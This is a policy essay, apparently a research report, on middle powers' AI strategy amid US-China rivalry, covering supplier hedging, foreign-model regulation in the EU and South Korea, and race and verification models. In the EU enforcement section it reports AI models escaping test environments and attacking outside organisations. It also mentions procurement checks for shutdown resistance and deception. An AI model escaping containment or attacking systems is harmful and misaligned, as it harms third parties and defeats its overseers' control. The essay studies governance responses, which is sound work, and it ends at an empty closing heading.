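According to *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, the gap might keep growing in such a world because the leader's advantage compounds if the best AI also does the fastest AI research. The paper assumes that access to AI outweighs every other factor in geopolitics, so its conclusion is stronger than most governments would need to accept.

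The names of the other three scenarios suggest which of the remaining combinations each one fits. The table's strategy for Chokepoint World is Carnegie's, and the other three strategies are inferences from the two variables.

| Scenario | Progress | Frontier premium | Strategy that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Hold something the United States can't easily replace, so that it hesitates to cut the state off |
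| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Qualify for a high tier through strong security, and keep a fallback for routine work |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Reorganise companies and public services quickly around models that everyone can get |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Apply cheap models in industries where the country is already strong |

Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* describes a form of tiered access in which different countries get different versions of the same American system. A state in a lower tier would keep its service but lack the most advanced capabilities. It could try to move up by running well-protected data centres and enforcing export controls, though it would still depend on Washington's judgement.

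If the premium is small, access matters less than how a country uses it. When progress is slow, that fits Leicht and Ball's advice to concentrate on adoption. Fast progress leaves a country far less time to retrain workers and change how its companies operate, and its competitors have equally good tools.

It is hard to tell which scenario the world is in. The two variables are related, since heavy spending on compute could both speed up progress and widen the lead, and conditions can change over time. The measured gap between open and closed models, roughly three to eight months, doesn't show which scenario holds either, because the importance of a four-month lag, for example, depends on how much models improve in that time.

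Governments therefore need choices that work in more than one scenario. Carnegie's main example is a hard-to-replace position in the supply chain, which few states have. When the right choice is unclear, Carnegie advises governments to keep options open, gather information and insure against the most dangerous outcomes. It warns against waiting for certainty, and notes that China would be worse off today if it had not built its electric-vehicle infrastructure in the 2010s. ORF Middle East recommends planning for exit from any supplier and making systems work together from the start. Almost any state can do that, and it would help in all four scenarios.

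### A worked example

The following calculation is an original illustration with invented numbers. It compares two choices over one year. A state can side with one power and keep no fallback, or it can hedge and risk the power's displeasure. Five quantities matter:

- *a* is the value of full access to that power's AI, set at 100.
- *b* is the value of the fallback, set at 60 to begin with.
- *q* is the chance of a cut-off whatever the state does, set at 10 per cent.
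- *p* is the added chance that the power expels the state for hedging.
- *c* is the cost of keeping the fallback ready, set at 3.

A state that sides with one power gets *a* if it keeps access and nothing if it is cut off, which happens with probability *q*, so its expected result is (1 − *q*)*a*. A hedging state is cut off with the higher probability *q* + *p*, but it then has a fallback worth *b*. Hedging costs *c* in either case, so the expected result is (1 − *q* − *p*)*a* + (*q* + *p*)*b* − *c*.

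Subtracting one from the other shows that hedging is better when (*q* + *p*)*b* is greater than *pa* + *c*. The left side is the expected value of the fallback, and the right side is the expected loss from expulsion plus the cost of upkeep.

| Chance of expulsion (*p*) | Value of fallback (*b*) | (*q* + *p*)*b* | *pa* + *c* | Result of siding | Result of hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60 | 7.2 | 5 | 90 | **92.2** |
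| 10% | 60 | 12 | 13 | **90** | 89 |
| 10% | 80 | 16 | 13 | 90 | **93** |

In the first case, the supplier mostly tolerates hedging. The state gives up 3 for its fallback and accepts a small risk of expulsion, but the protection is worth more than both.

In the second case, hedging doubles the chance of losing access, from 10 to 20 per cent. The state uses its fallback more often, but each time it gets something worth 60 instead of something worth 100, so siding is slightly better.

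The threat is just as serious in the third case, but the fallback is now worth 80. The state would lose 20 instead of 40 if expelled, so hedging is again the better choice. Better open-weight models therefore weaken a threat to expel hedgers, even if the power making it is just as determined.

Rearranging the same condition gives the largest risk of expulsion that a hedging state should accept, (*qb* − *c*) / (*a* − *b*), where *a* − *b* is the frontier premium. This limit is 7.5 per cent if the fallback is worth 60 and 25 per cent if it is worth 80.

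In Chokepoint World, the fallback is worth less, which lowers this limit, but a cut-off is more likely, which raises it. If *b* fell to 30 and *q* rose to 30 per cent, the limit would be about 8.6 per cent, slightly higher than in the original case. So hedging can still be worthwhile with a weak fallback if the main supplier is unreliable enough.

### Putting real values on the risks

Nobody has good estimates of these quantities. The June 2026 cut-off lasted eighteen days, about 5 per cent of a year. If a government treats *q* as the share of the year it expects to spend without access, one such episode a year gives a *q* of about 0.05. A fallback worth 60 would then deliver about 3, which would only just cover its upkeep and leave nothing to offset any added risk of expulsion.

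Leicht's *Cut Off* is more pessimistic, predicting that access to frontier AI will soon be scarce and selective. His *Beware the Permanent Periphery* gives three reasons why American developers and their government might favour some customers: distillation, misuse and a shortage of tokens. A loyal ally can help reduce the first two by guarding its systems and checking its users. It can't do much about a shortage if American buyers come first, so siding with the United States reduces *q* only to a limited extent.

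The chance of expulsion may be small, since Washington has so far only warned about belonging to both coalitions. Expulsion from Pax Silica also wouldn't automatically end access to American chips and models, although *p* is based on the assumption that it would. But Washington may be less patient with states that lack Kazakhstan's minerals.

The value of a fallback depends on the work. Open-weight models can handle most office tasks, but Leicht argues in *Import Imperatives* that a country will probably need the best AI for some purposes, and that a responsible government shouldn't give up access to it. A tax office might have a fallback worth 80, while a cyber defence agency's might be worth only 20. On the agency's numbers alone, siding is the better choice even with a 2 per cent risk of expulsion (2.4 against 5). But the government has to weigh both offices together, because an expulsion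 would affect both.

A third option sacrifices less than either of those in the table. A state can side with one power and keep a fallback that power doesn't object to, such as an American open-weight model or a Chinese one running quietly on its own computers. With *b* at 60 and no added risk, this yields 93, more than siding or hedging in the first two cases. Japan seems to be moving this way. Takahiro Tsuchiya of Kyoto University of Foreign Studies told the Associated Press that it works closely with the United States on chips and standards but won't reject cheaper Chinese models for "lower-risk applications".

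Open ties to both powers therefore need to bring a state something besides a backup AI model. According to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, Kazakhstan wanted technology from both and a say in the rules.

### What the calculation leaves out

In the second case, siding scores one point higher than hedging on average, but a cut-off leaves the siding state with nothing and the hedging state with 57 points. A government whose hospitals run on foreign AI might still prefer to hedge.

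Military protection can matter more than anything in the formula. In the first case, hedging is no longer worthwhile if an expelled state also loses something worth more than 110, which is more than the AI is worth. American protection could easily be worth that much to Japan or Taiwan. Kazakhstan risks much less by hedging because it has no American defence guarantee to lose.

China could also punish a state for siding with the United States, for example by delaying its rare-earth licences. In the second case, hedging would be the better choice if the expected loss from such retaliation were more than one point.

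Lock-in is harder to include in a single-year calculation. Once a state has trained its staff and written its software for one supplier, leaving becomes more expensive each year. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, warns that early commitment can leave a state with technology it can't easily replace and rules that don't fit the system that eventually prevails. Hedging doesn't rule this out, since a state can become stuck with its second supplier too. Leicht, in *The Awareness Gap*, worries that China will offer AI infrastructure to countries that prepared too late, in exchange for lasting dependence.

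The formula also treats *q* as fixed, but a state could bargain over it. The research organisation Forethought proposes that middle powers help the United States compete with China and demand continued access to frontier AI in return. A guarantee that cut the risk of losing access from 10 per cent to below 7.8 per cent would make siding the better choice in the first case. Forethought acknowledges that the difficulty is making sure the reward arrives. Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, objects that tying European industry to American frontier developers would only deepen their hold over it. Her objection is reasonable if Europe hands over its industrial data in return for a promise that a later administration can withdraw.

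### Whether neutrality can last

Several analysts think states will soon have to choose. Tran writes that staying outside both camps is harder than in the original Cold War because trade, technology and finance now tie states to both powers. Experts told the Associated Press that the opportunity to choose freely may be shrinking. American officials have hardened their tone. In January 2026 Jacob Helberg, who runs Pax Silica, said he wasn't interested in a "purity test" and that the United States would lose its friends by applying one (Wong, Babic and Ilovski, 2026, *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI*). By August his department was drafting a demand for exclusivity.

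According to *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (Leicht, 2025), whether middle powers can hedge depends on how the great powers treat AI. If both treat it like a weapon and share it only with trusted partners, middle powers have to pick a patron. If both treat it like oil and want to sell it, a country with a good source of revenue can buy from either and even play one off against the other. The hardest case is when the United States restricts its technology while China, some months behind, spreads its own cheaply, because a state that accepts the Chinese technology may later find that it needed the American technology.

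The situation in late 2026 looks most like that last case, though neither power fits it neatly. Washington restricted two models in June but also promotes AI exports, and Beijing encourages open-weight releases while drafting controls on them.

Rivalry between the United States and China can give undecided states more to bargain with. Kyle Chan of Brookings calls them "swing countries", because China has to court them to build a coalition. China has provided grants and loans for projects that use or support AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries, according to figures from the research lab AidData cited by the Associated Press. The United States also has reason to make good offers. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes the US lead as a narrow and probably shrinking window to shape how AI spreads.

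Some governments still deal with both sides. Saudi Arabia's Humain has a platform built on a Chinese open model, and the country has a deal with Nvidia for advanced chips. Indonesia, a founding member of WAICO, is due to host 170,000 Nvidia processors on the island of Batam from early 2027. IntelliNews' *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026) reports that Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan both pushed back after the draft letter became public. Ian Bremmer, in GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world’s AI alliances?* (2026), doubts that governments should bet on Trump's policies, which may not last.

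These cases show that dealing with both powers is still possible, but not that it gets a state better terms. The best-documented American concessions went to the UAE, whose leading AI company had already given up Huawei. A rival offer strengthens a state's bargaining position only if it meets the same need. Chinese models can compete with American ones on price, but China can't yet match the chip shipments Washington has licensed for the Gulf. A state may therefore be able to stay neutral in its choice of models long after it has to choose a chip supplier.

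Many hedging states aren't pivotal to anyone. The Carnegie Endowment distinguishes hedging, in which a state keeps its options open because it can't predict the winner, from being a swing state, whose choice affects the contest. Wong and colleagues think Southeast Asian countries can draw on both powers "to a surprising degree", but that for Cambodia and Laos hedging matters far less than building skills. They report that even Malaysia needs 50,000 engineers and produces 5,000 engineering graduates a year. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) describes African developers' choice of model as a practical matter of affordability, access and agency.

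Singapore may be a better test than Kazakhstan, which signed both agreements before anyone outside Washington knew of the draft letter. Singapore was among the first members of Pax Silica, and in October it said it was also considering joining WAICO. If it joins after Washington's public warning, American officials will have to decide whether to penalise a close partner or leave the warning unenforced.

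## What states can require of models built abroad

A smaller state can choose between American and Chinese models, but in either case a foreign company has already settled what the model can do. The model's training and the developer's response to problems found in tests determine whether it can help someone make a biological weapon, whether it resists being shut down, and how well it is aligned, meaning how well it pursues the goals its developers and users intend. Every application built on the model inherits these properties.

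An importing state acts after a model has been developed. It can set conditions for selling the model, forbid certain uses, and decide what its own offices buy. A paper from the Hoover Institution, a Californian think tank, argues that no jurisdiction can limit by itself what capabilities exist, and that people wrongly infer that regulating development is feasible because regulating use is. The two are not fully separate, because a company may have to change how it trains or tests a model to meet conditions of sale.

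### Rules in twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues searched the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of twenty AI middle powers up to 30 July 2026 and found 101 documents that address general-purpose AI or its particular risks. They divided these into 382 provisions and recorded whom each one binds and how strongly. They also recorded where a completed search found nothing. An AI model did much of the first extraction, and the researchers checked each entry against the original text.

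The study covers four areas, which run from the anticipation of harm to the reporting of it:

| Area | How much exists | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing systemic risk | Provisions in 16 jurisdictions | Fewer than a quarter send the result to a named authority |
| Evaluating models and verifying claims | 136 provisions | Six are in binding law |
| Prohibitions and monitoring | 127 prohibitions | 56 per cent don't say who would notice a breach |
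| Reporting serious incidents | 27 provisions | Three set both a deadline and a consequence for missing it |

Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions address at least three areas (fifteen according to one passage of the paper), but only 22 per cent of the provisions are binding. The EU and Brazil account for more than half of the binding provisions, and ten jurisdictions have none of their own. According to the paper's abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers, but the body of the paper counts one article of South Korea's law as such a duty.

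Binding rules usually apply to people or organisations within the country rather than to the foreign developer. A 2025 resolution of Brazil's National Council of Justice requires courts to report harmful incidents involving generative AI within 72 hours and provides for corrective orders. It is one of the three complete reporting duties in the study, but it does not involve the company that built the model. Similarly, 90 of the prohibitions forbid a use of AI and only 24 forbid a capability, so most can be enforced only after someone has misused a system.

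Legal texts do not fully reflect practice. Japan has no binding law on general-purpose AI, yet a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". The study also leaves out defence and national security, where governments may impose strict conditions without publishing them. The researchers drew their four areas partly from EU law, so the EU was likely to score well.

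### South Korea's threshold

South Korea is the only jurisdiction in the study, apart from the EU, that has imposed binding duties on providers of advanced models. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026) explains that the operator of a "high-performance" system, trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, may have to manage risks and protect users throughout the system's life. The US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* advises American companies to assess compliance before they launch in Korea, which is when an importing state has leverage over them.

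The EU also has a technical threshold for general-purpose models, ten times lower than South Korea's, although Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* presents the threshold as the main difference between the two. The EU treats a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a systemic risk unless its developer successfully argues otherwise. South Korea's threshold is 10²⁶, and a model must also be state of the art and meet a test of severity to be covered. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore fall under the EU's strictest rules but outside Korea's.

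Korea's law covers few models. The Asia Business Daily reported that in September 2025, when the decree was still a draft, no Korean or foreign model met even the computing threshold, although the government expected some to do so. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that the draft also raised the possibility of a grace period after the law took effect.

The law has gaps even for the models it covers. Schwab and colleagues found that it doesn't list weapons of mass destruction or loss of control among the risks to assess, and that it provides no channel for reporting serious incidents. Korea's only reporting provision is in voluntary guidelines for financial companies. A bank might report a model's failure, but the model's developer would have no duty to report anything. When the study went to press, the government was consulting on a further notice that might close part of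 this gap.

### The EU's powers and their first test

The EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, as planned in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A developer whose model poses systemic risk must carry out adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The Commission can now demand information and evaluate models itself. It can also restrict a model's access to the European market or fine the developer up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

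A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains in more detail how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers its chapter on safety and security the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and protect their models. Companies that refuse to sign the code must still obey the Act (Chatham House, *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics*, 2025). Signing doesn't guarantee compliance either, because only formal European standards create a legal presumption of compliance, and Schwab and colleagues found that none yet exists for general-purpose models.

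Two accidents led to the first test of these powers. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face. Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that in October the Commission asked both companies for more detail, including whether any EU-based organisation was affected.

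*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were "currently assessing the replies received". As of 6 December, the Commission had received answers to its questions but had not announced proceedings or imposed a fine.

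Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act reaches this far. Both incidents happened during testing, and the Act exempts research. Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the exemption covers the tests, European law applies mainly once a model is ready for sale, after its developer has made the important decisions. If it doesn't, the Commission can examine how companies in California contain their agents before release, bringing it closer to the development stage than any other importing government has come.

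The strongest penalty, keeping a model off the European market, may be the hardest to use because it would affect European hospitals and companies much as Washington's order did in June 2026. A fine is a more believable threat because it hurts the developer without taking anything away from its customers. But even fines need investigators who understand the technology. Soder and Prović (2025) wrote in *From Code to Compliance* that the Code's success would depend on the political will and institutional capacity to enforce it, and some observers think the AI Office has too few resources for its task.

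### Different paperwork or a different model

If EU rules change how companies build their models, people in every country that buys those models benefit. Lawyers call this influence beyond the EU's borders the Brussels effect. It can happen because other governments copy the law or because companies find it simplest to follow the European standard everywhere.

Few countries have copied the EU's AI Act. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found that Peru had passed two AI laws patterned on the EU's and that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. None of the jurisdictions outside the EU that Schwab and colleagues studied has adopted the EU's category of general-purpose models by name. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, sets out an alternative view in which the AI Act is one approach among several and regulators cooperate more with one another.

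The second route is more contested. The economist Joel Christoph thinks AI differs from data protection, where companies rebuilt their databases and consent systems to satisfy the EU and then had no reason to keep a weaker version elsewhere. An AI developer can ship the same model everywhere and change only the documents, giving European customers the full risk assessment and others the legal minimum. Producing separate documents costs little because the expensive part, training the model, is already done.

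Victoire Iradukunda of the ILINA Program, which studies AI safety from an African perspective, argues by contrast that a company that signs the Code ends up following it worldwide, because the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, not the products built on it, and making a separate model for each market would cost too much. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) likewise predicted that the Code would move frontier companies towards safer practices.

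The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where the EU may eventually require changes to the model itself. Whether users outside the EU benefit depends on the kind of measure. If a test reveals a dangerous ability and the developer trains it out of the model, users in Nairobi get the safer version along with users in Paris. If the developer instead adds a filter that screens requests, it could run that filter for European customers alone. It could limit a risk report to one market even more easily.

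Testing practices are the hardest to vary by market. A developer tests a new model before it has any European or American customers, so better containment during testing would protect everyone. If the Commission gets OpenAI or Anthropic to make such changes, that would be good evidence for Iradukunda's position, while a fine followed by longer reports would favour Christoph's.

*The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) describes a compliance team that has to choose between writing a report for Europe alone and writing one that regulators elsewhere can also use. The second kind of report would help countries such as Kenya, which has a bill with demanding duties but few ways to get this information from developers on its own.

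### The case against regulating from outside

*Middle powers in AI governance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the hope behind many of these rules, that strict conditions for market access could push AI developers towards safer practices. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, thinks this hope is out of date, but he doesn't rely on the paperwork argument. He accepts that developers can't easily build separate products for each market, so market rules in effect regulate development, and he calls the Code's safety chapter an effective tool.

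His objection is political. He expects that once a rule becomes a real burden, the developer will ask the US administration for help and the Europeans will give way. Outside regulation worked best when mid-level officials could agree on it quietly, and AI now gets too much attention for that. He also doubts that the Code adds much to California's transparency law, Senate Bill 53.

Leicht goes further and argues that such regulation is counterproductive. He says it lets opponents in the United States dismiss AI safety as a European import. Safety advocates in the smaller states also lose credibility when they ask a government to use its limited influence over Washington on a global cause. He would rather they helped governments protect their own people from AI misuse and economic decline.

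The record so far partly supports Leicht's prediction. The EU has repeatedly delayed other parts of the AI Act, and the 2026 amendments removed the Commission's power to give a code of practice general legal validity. But the Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule, and within three months it was questioning two leading American developers, both of which replied. Leicht's prediction is about what happens when enforcement becomes costly, however, and a request for information places little burden on a developer. An investigation that ends in a large fine would test the prediction properly.

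There is less evidence for the claim of a backlash. Leicht plausibly reports that American advocates have to defend themselves against the charge of importing European ideas, but he doesn't show that this has stopped any particular law from passing. California enacted Senate Bill 53 less than three months after the Commission published the Code, so European rules didn't stop American legislators from adopting related ones.

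Most of these states already do what he advises. Schwab and colleagues note that the great majority of these states' rules concern procurement, public services, online platforms and banks. Outside the EU and Korea, the states have hardly any binding regulation of frontier developers to abandon.

### American trade threats

Leicht's fear of retaliation has a firmer basis. In August 2025 Donald Trump threatened countries whose digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory with higher tariffs and restrictions on American chip exports. Two months earlier, Canada had dropped its digital services tax after he broke off trade talks over it. Neither dispute was about AI safety, but the same threats could be used against a country that fines an AI company. The Supreme Court has since ruled against Trump's emergency tariffs, but the government's power over chip licences rests on other laws.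 Chip restrictions are probably the more worrying threat for a state building data centres.

Competition can push governments to relax their AI rules even without a threat. CEPA's *The Washington Effect* describes European leaders who called for a pause in the AI Act because they feared falling behind a deregulating United States. American companies also lobby governments directly. CCIA (2025), a trade association for technology firms, asked Seoul to revise its draft decree, objecting to its transparency duties and impact assessments, among other things. Korea still brought its law into force on time.

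The EU can take more of this risk than most, since American developers want access to its large market. A developer could withdraw a model from Chile or Kenya with little effect on its revenue. Chile's AI bill has been before its legislature since 2024, and two Chilean experts told Schwab and colleagues that they didn't expect it to advance in its present form. They cited domestic opposition and a change of government, so American pressure isn't the only reason strict bills stall.

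### Conditions for government buyers

A government that can't regulate a developer can still refuse to buy from it. Under Japan's June 2026 guideline, suppliers of generative AI to the government complete check sheets on testing and conformity, and officials verify the system before release and again after a major model update. The Australian state of New South Wales has one of the most direct rules on alignment in the study. It requires its agencies to ask whether an AI system can be shut down without resistance and whether it shows signs of deception or self-preservation.

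Supervisors can extend such conditions to private buyers. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates expects the financial institutions it licenses to have qualified outsiders review their AI suppliers' cybersecurity every year. This is guidance, but an institution that ignores it risks losing its licence.

These conditions require evidence about a system. Schwab and colleagues found no conditions in the instruments they studied that favour domestic suppliers, the kind Leicht warns against. A demand for evidence treats American and Chinese models alike, so it is harder for Washington to attack as discrimination. The Brookings procurement plan is different because it would use public orders to build up the middle powers' own suppliers.

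How well these conditions work depends on the tests behind them. Most of the instruments in the study name a type of test without saying what counts as passing, and 90 of the 136 evaluation provisions let organisations assess themselves. A frontier developer may also choose to lose a small buyer's contract rather than answer its questions, which is a reason for several governments to ask for the same evidence. A ministry that downloads an open-weight model may have no supplier to fill in the check sheet, and would then have to do the testing itself.

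## How great-power rivalry affects cooperation on safety

Developers take risks during training because they fear a rival will overtake them, and conditions of sale do little about those risks. Governments have the same fear, so the United States and China might each prefer slower, more careful development yet refuse to slow down alone. Smaller states would share the harm from an accident but are not part of the US-China talks. Those talks resumed in September 2026 and have so far produced a few loosely worded promises and a plan for the two countries to warn each other about serious incidents.

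### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known mathematical model of an AI race, in which several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which reuses the model, describes capability as how fast a team could work if it took no precautions. Each team also chooses a safety effort, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

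The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care which team succeeds, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety effort is its lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1:

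*s* = lead / *e*

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.9, team B has 0.6, and enmity is 0.5. A's lead is 0.3, so its safety effort is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40 per cent. To overtake A, B would have to cut its own safety effort to just under 0.3, which would make winning worth slightly less than 0.3. If B lets A win, it has a 60 per cent chance of an outcome it values at 0.5, which is worth 0.3. B therefore has no reason to take the extra risk. If A raised its safety effort to 0.7, B could win with a safety effort of nearly 0.4. Winning would then be worth nearly 0.4 to B, more than the 0.35 it could expect from losing.

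With enmity at 1, A's safety effort falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70 per cent, although neither team's ability has changed.

The paper also has formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know nobody's, including their own. With *µ* set at 1, the formulas give these average chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows its own | Everyone's capability known |
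|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity between teams always makes disaster more likely. Adding teams usually does too, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors.

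Teams are safest when they know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut corners. But when enmity is low, as in the rows where it is 0.5, knowing every team's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own.

These percentages are not forecasts, and some of the assumptions behind them are weak. The most doubtful is that safety always slows development, which later work has often assumed too. In *To regulate or not* (2019), for example, careful developers use more resources and move more slowly than careless ones. But some safety techniques also make models more useful. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements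 of its answers. Companies have a commercial reason to do such work even in a race. The assumption is more plausible when safety means months of extra testing, or not training a system that nobody knows how to control.

The model also has a single finish line and a single winner, whereas real developers release new systems every few months and can learn from smaller accidents. The teams in the model never make agreements. Armstrong and his co-authors thought this should change, and suggested building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

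### When both sides would rather hold back

In some games, each side prefers to be careful as long as the other is careful too. Game theorists call these assurance games. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a simple version in which two developers each choose to be always safe or always unsafe. Unsafe developers move faster but may lose everything in a disaster. If that risk is 70 per cent, the paper's formulas give a developer these average payoffs:

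| Developer's choice | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe | 36.5 | 20.4 |

A developer does better by being safe if its rival is safe (59 versus 36.5) and by being unsafe if its rival is unsafe (20.4 versus 5.4). Both outcomes are stable, and both developers prefer the safe one, so each mainly needs to be confident about what the other will do.

At a risk of 30 per cent, each side does better by being unsafe, whatever its rival does. Both would score higher if both were safe (59 each instead of 47.6), but each would be tempted to break a promise even if it trusted the other, so an agreement would need penalties as well as reassurance. Mutual restraint becomes stable at a risk of about 52 per cent, and racing stops being stable above about 92 per cent. These thresholds depend on the prizes chosen for the game, so they are not estimates of how dangerous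 real AI would have to be for the same shifts to occur.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds the same pattern in a game where two firms can change their speed at any time. When the hazard is low, they race. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium. At levels in between, they may race or hold back. Faster progress in safety research favours holding back. But under one of the paper's main assumptions about how the hazard grows, the firms can still race even if safety research advances almost as fast as AI.

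Officials' beliefs about the danger of AI matter as much as the danger itself. If the American and Chinese governments both think the risk is small, neither will want to limit development, even if each could prove its compliance to the other. Fear of losing the race could have the same effect. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed worse. It also argues that racing encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety research.

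### What each side could check

Secrecy is a particular problem in an assurance game, because a government that cannot see what its rival is training has to allow for the worst case. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports a finding by Fudenberg and Koh that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their capabilities.

Verification means checking a claim that the other side has already made, such as how much compute it used. It is a narrower task than an open-ended search for secrets, but inspectors can still learn more than they came for. Bucknall and colleagues discuss several things that rivals might check:

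| Claim | Possible check | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Where AI chips are and what kind they are | Data-centre inspections and spot checks on shipments | Details of the hardware, its weaknesses and the site's security |
| How much compute a training run used | Tamper-resistant mechanisms in or beside the chips | How the chips work |
| Which data a model was trained on | A test of whether a given dataset and model match | The data and the model, unless cryptography hides them |
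| How a model performed in tests | An audit whose results others can confirm | What the model can do and how testers brought it out |
| How well a developer protects its model weights | An outside review without access to the weights | Gaps in the developer's security |

Most of these methods are at an early stage. Rivals also have to trust the checking equipment, since either side could hide a flaw in it and use that flaw to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools openly and paying people who find faults. They also point to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory using only certified sensors of an agreed resolution. An AI agreement could similarly fix in advance what inspectors can see.

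In the race model, by contrast, knowing a rival's capability often makes things worse, but the teams in that model have no agreement to monitor. In an assurance game, the useful information is whether the rival is keeping its promise, and a check would ideally confirm that without revealing who is ahead. That is hard with compute, because rivals can also use the figure that proves a developer stayed under a limit to roughly estimate how strong its model is.

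### A nuclear precedent

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with nuclear tests. In 1974 they signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground explosions to 150 kilotons, but they disagreed for years about how to measure each other's tests. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each government let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site. The treaty entered into force in 1990. Bucknall and colleagues cite the experiment as a case where technical cooperation between bitter rivals helped arms control.

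The example is encouraging because the two sides cooperated without first becoming friends. Their scientists worked on a narrow question of measurement, and the answer made a political agreement easier to accept.

The comparison between limits on nuclear tests and limits on AI training compute fails in several ways. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground and has a yield that instruments can estimate, but a dangerous training run uses the same chips and buildings as an ordinary one, and no instrument measures how harmful the resulting model could be. Governments also owned the nuclear weapons and the test sites, while private companies own most of the AI industry and make money from the systems an agreement would restrict. The treaty's limit was still meaningful after sixteen years of delay, but a compute limit would soon need revision because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable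 models with less computing.

### Safety topics that rivals can share

Governments can work together on safety without a treaty, but they risk helping a competitor. Bucknall and colleagues assess four areas of research by asking whether cooperation in each would advance dangerous capabilities generally, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information or give someone a chance to do damage, for instance by planting a backdoor.

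Verification and shared protocols are the best areas for the United States and China to cooperate on safety. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know, such as how to assess a risk before release or what to do when a model crosses a danger threshold. The two governments could also agree on what counts as an AI incident, or set common standards for protecting weights while keeping their own defences secret. The main danger is that governments and companies may use standard-setting to favour their own industries.

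Rivals would find it difficult to share infrastructure, because a joint computing cluster for safety research could also train powerful models. Sharing software for running tests carries less risk. Cooperating on evaluation is difficult too, because the methods testers use to bring out a model's full abilities can also improve the model. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tasks, and some products later built in this technique. Tests for cyberattack or weapons skills may also require secret knowledge. Rivals could more safely compare ways of making tests reliable, or study whether models produce false or biased content.

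In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away anything about the weapons. Rivals could share an AI safety technique in the same way if developers can describe it without revealing how they train their models.

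Bucknall and colleagues base these ratings on judgement, not on trials between rival governments. They do not compare how much cooperation in each area would improve safety, so the easiest topics to share may not be the most useful. American and Chinese researchers already collaborate on AI more than those of any other two countries. Since 2017, China has been the leading source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, although most of those papers have no foreign co-author.

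### Talks between Washington and Beijing

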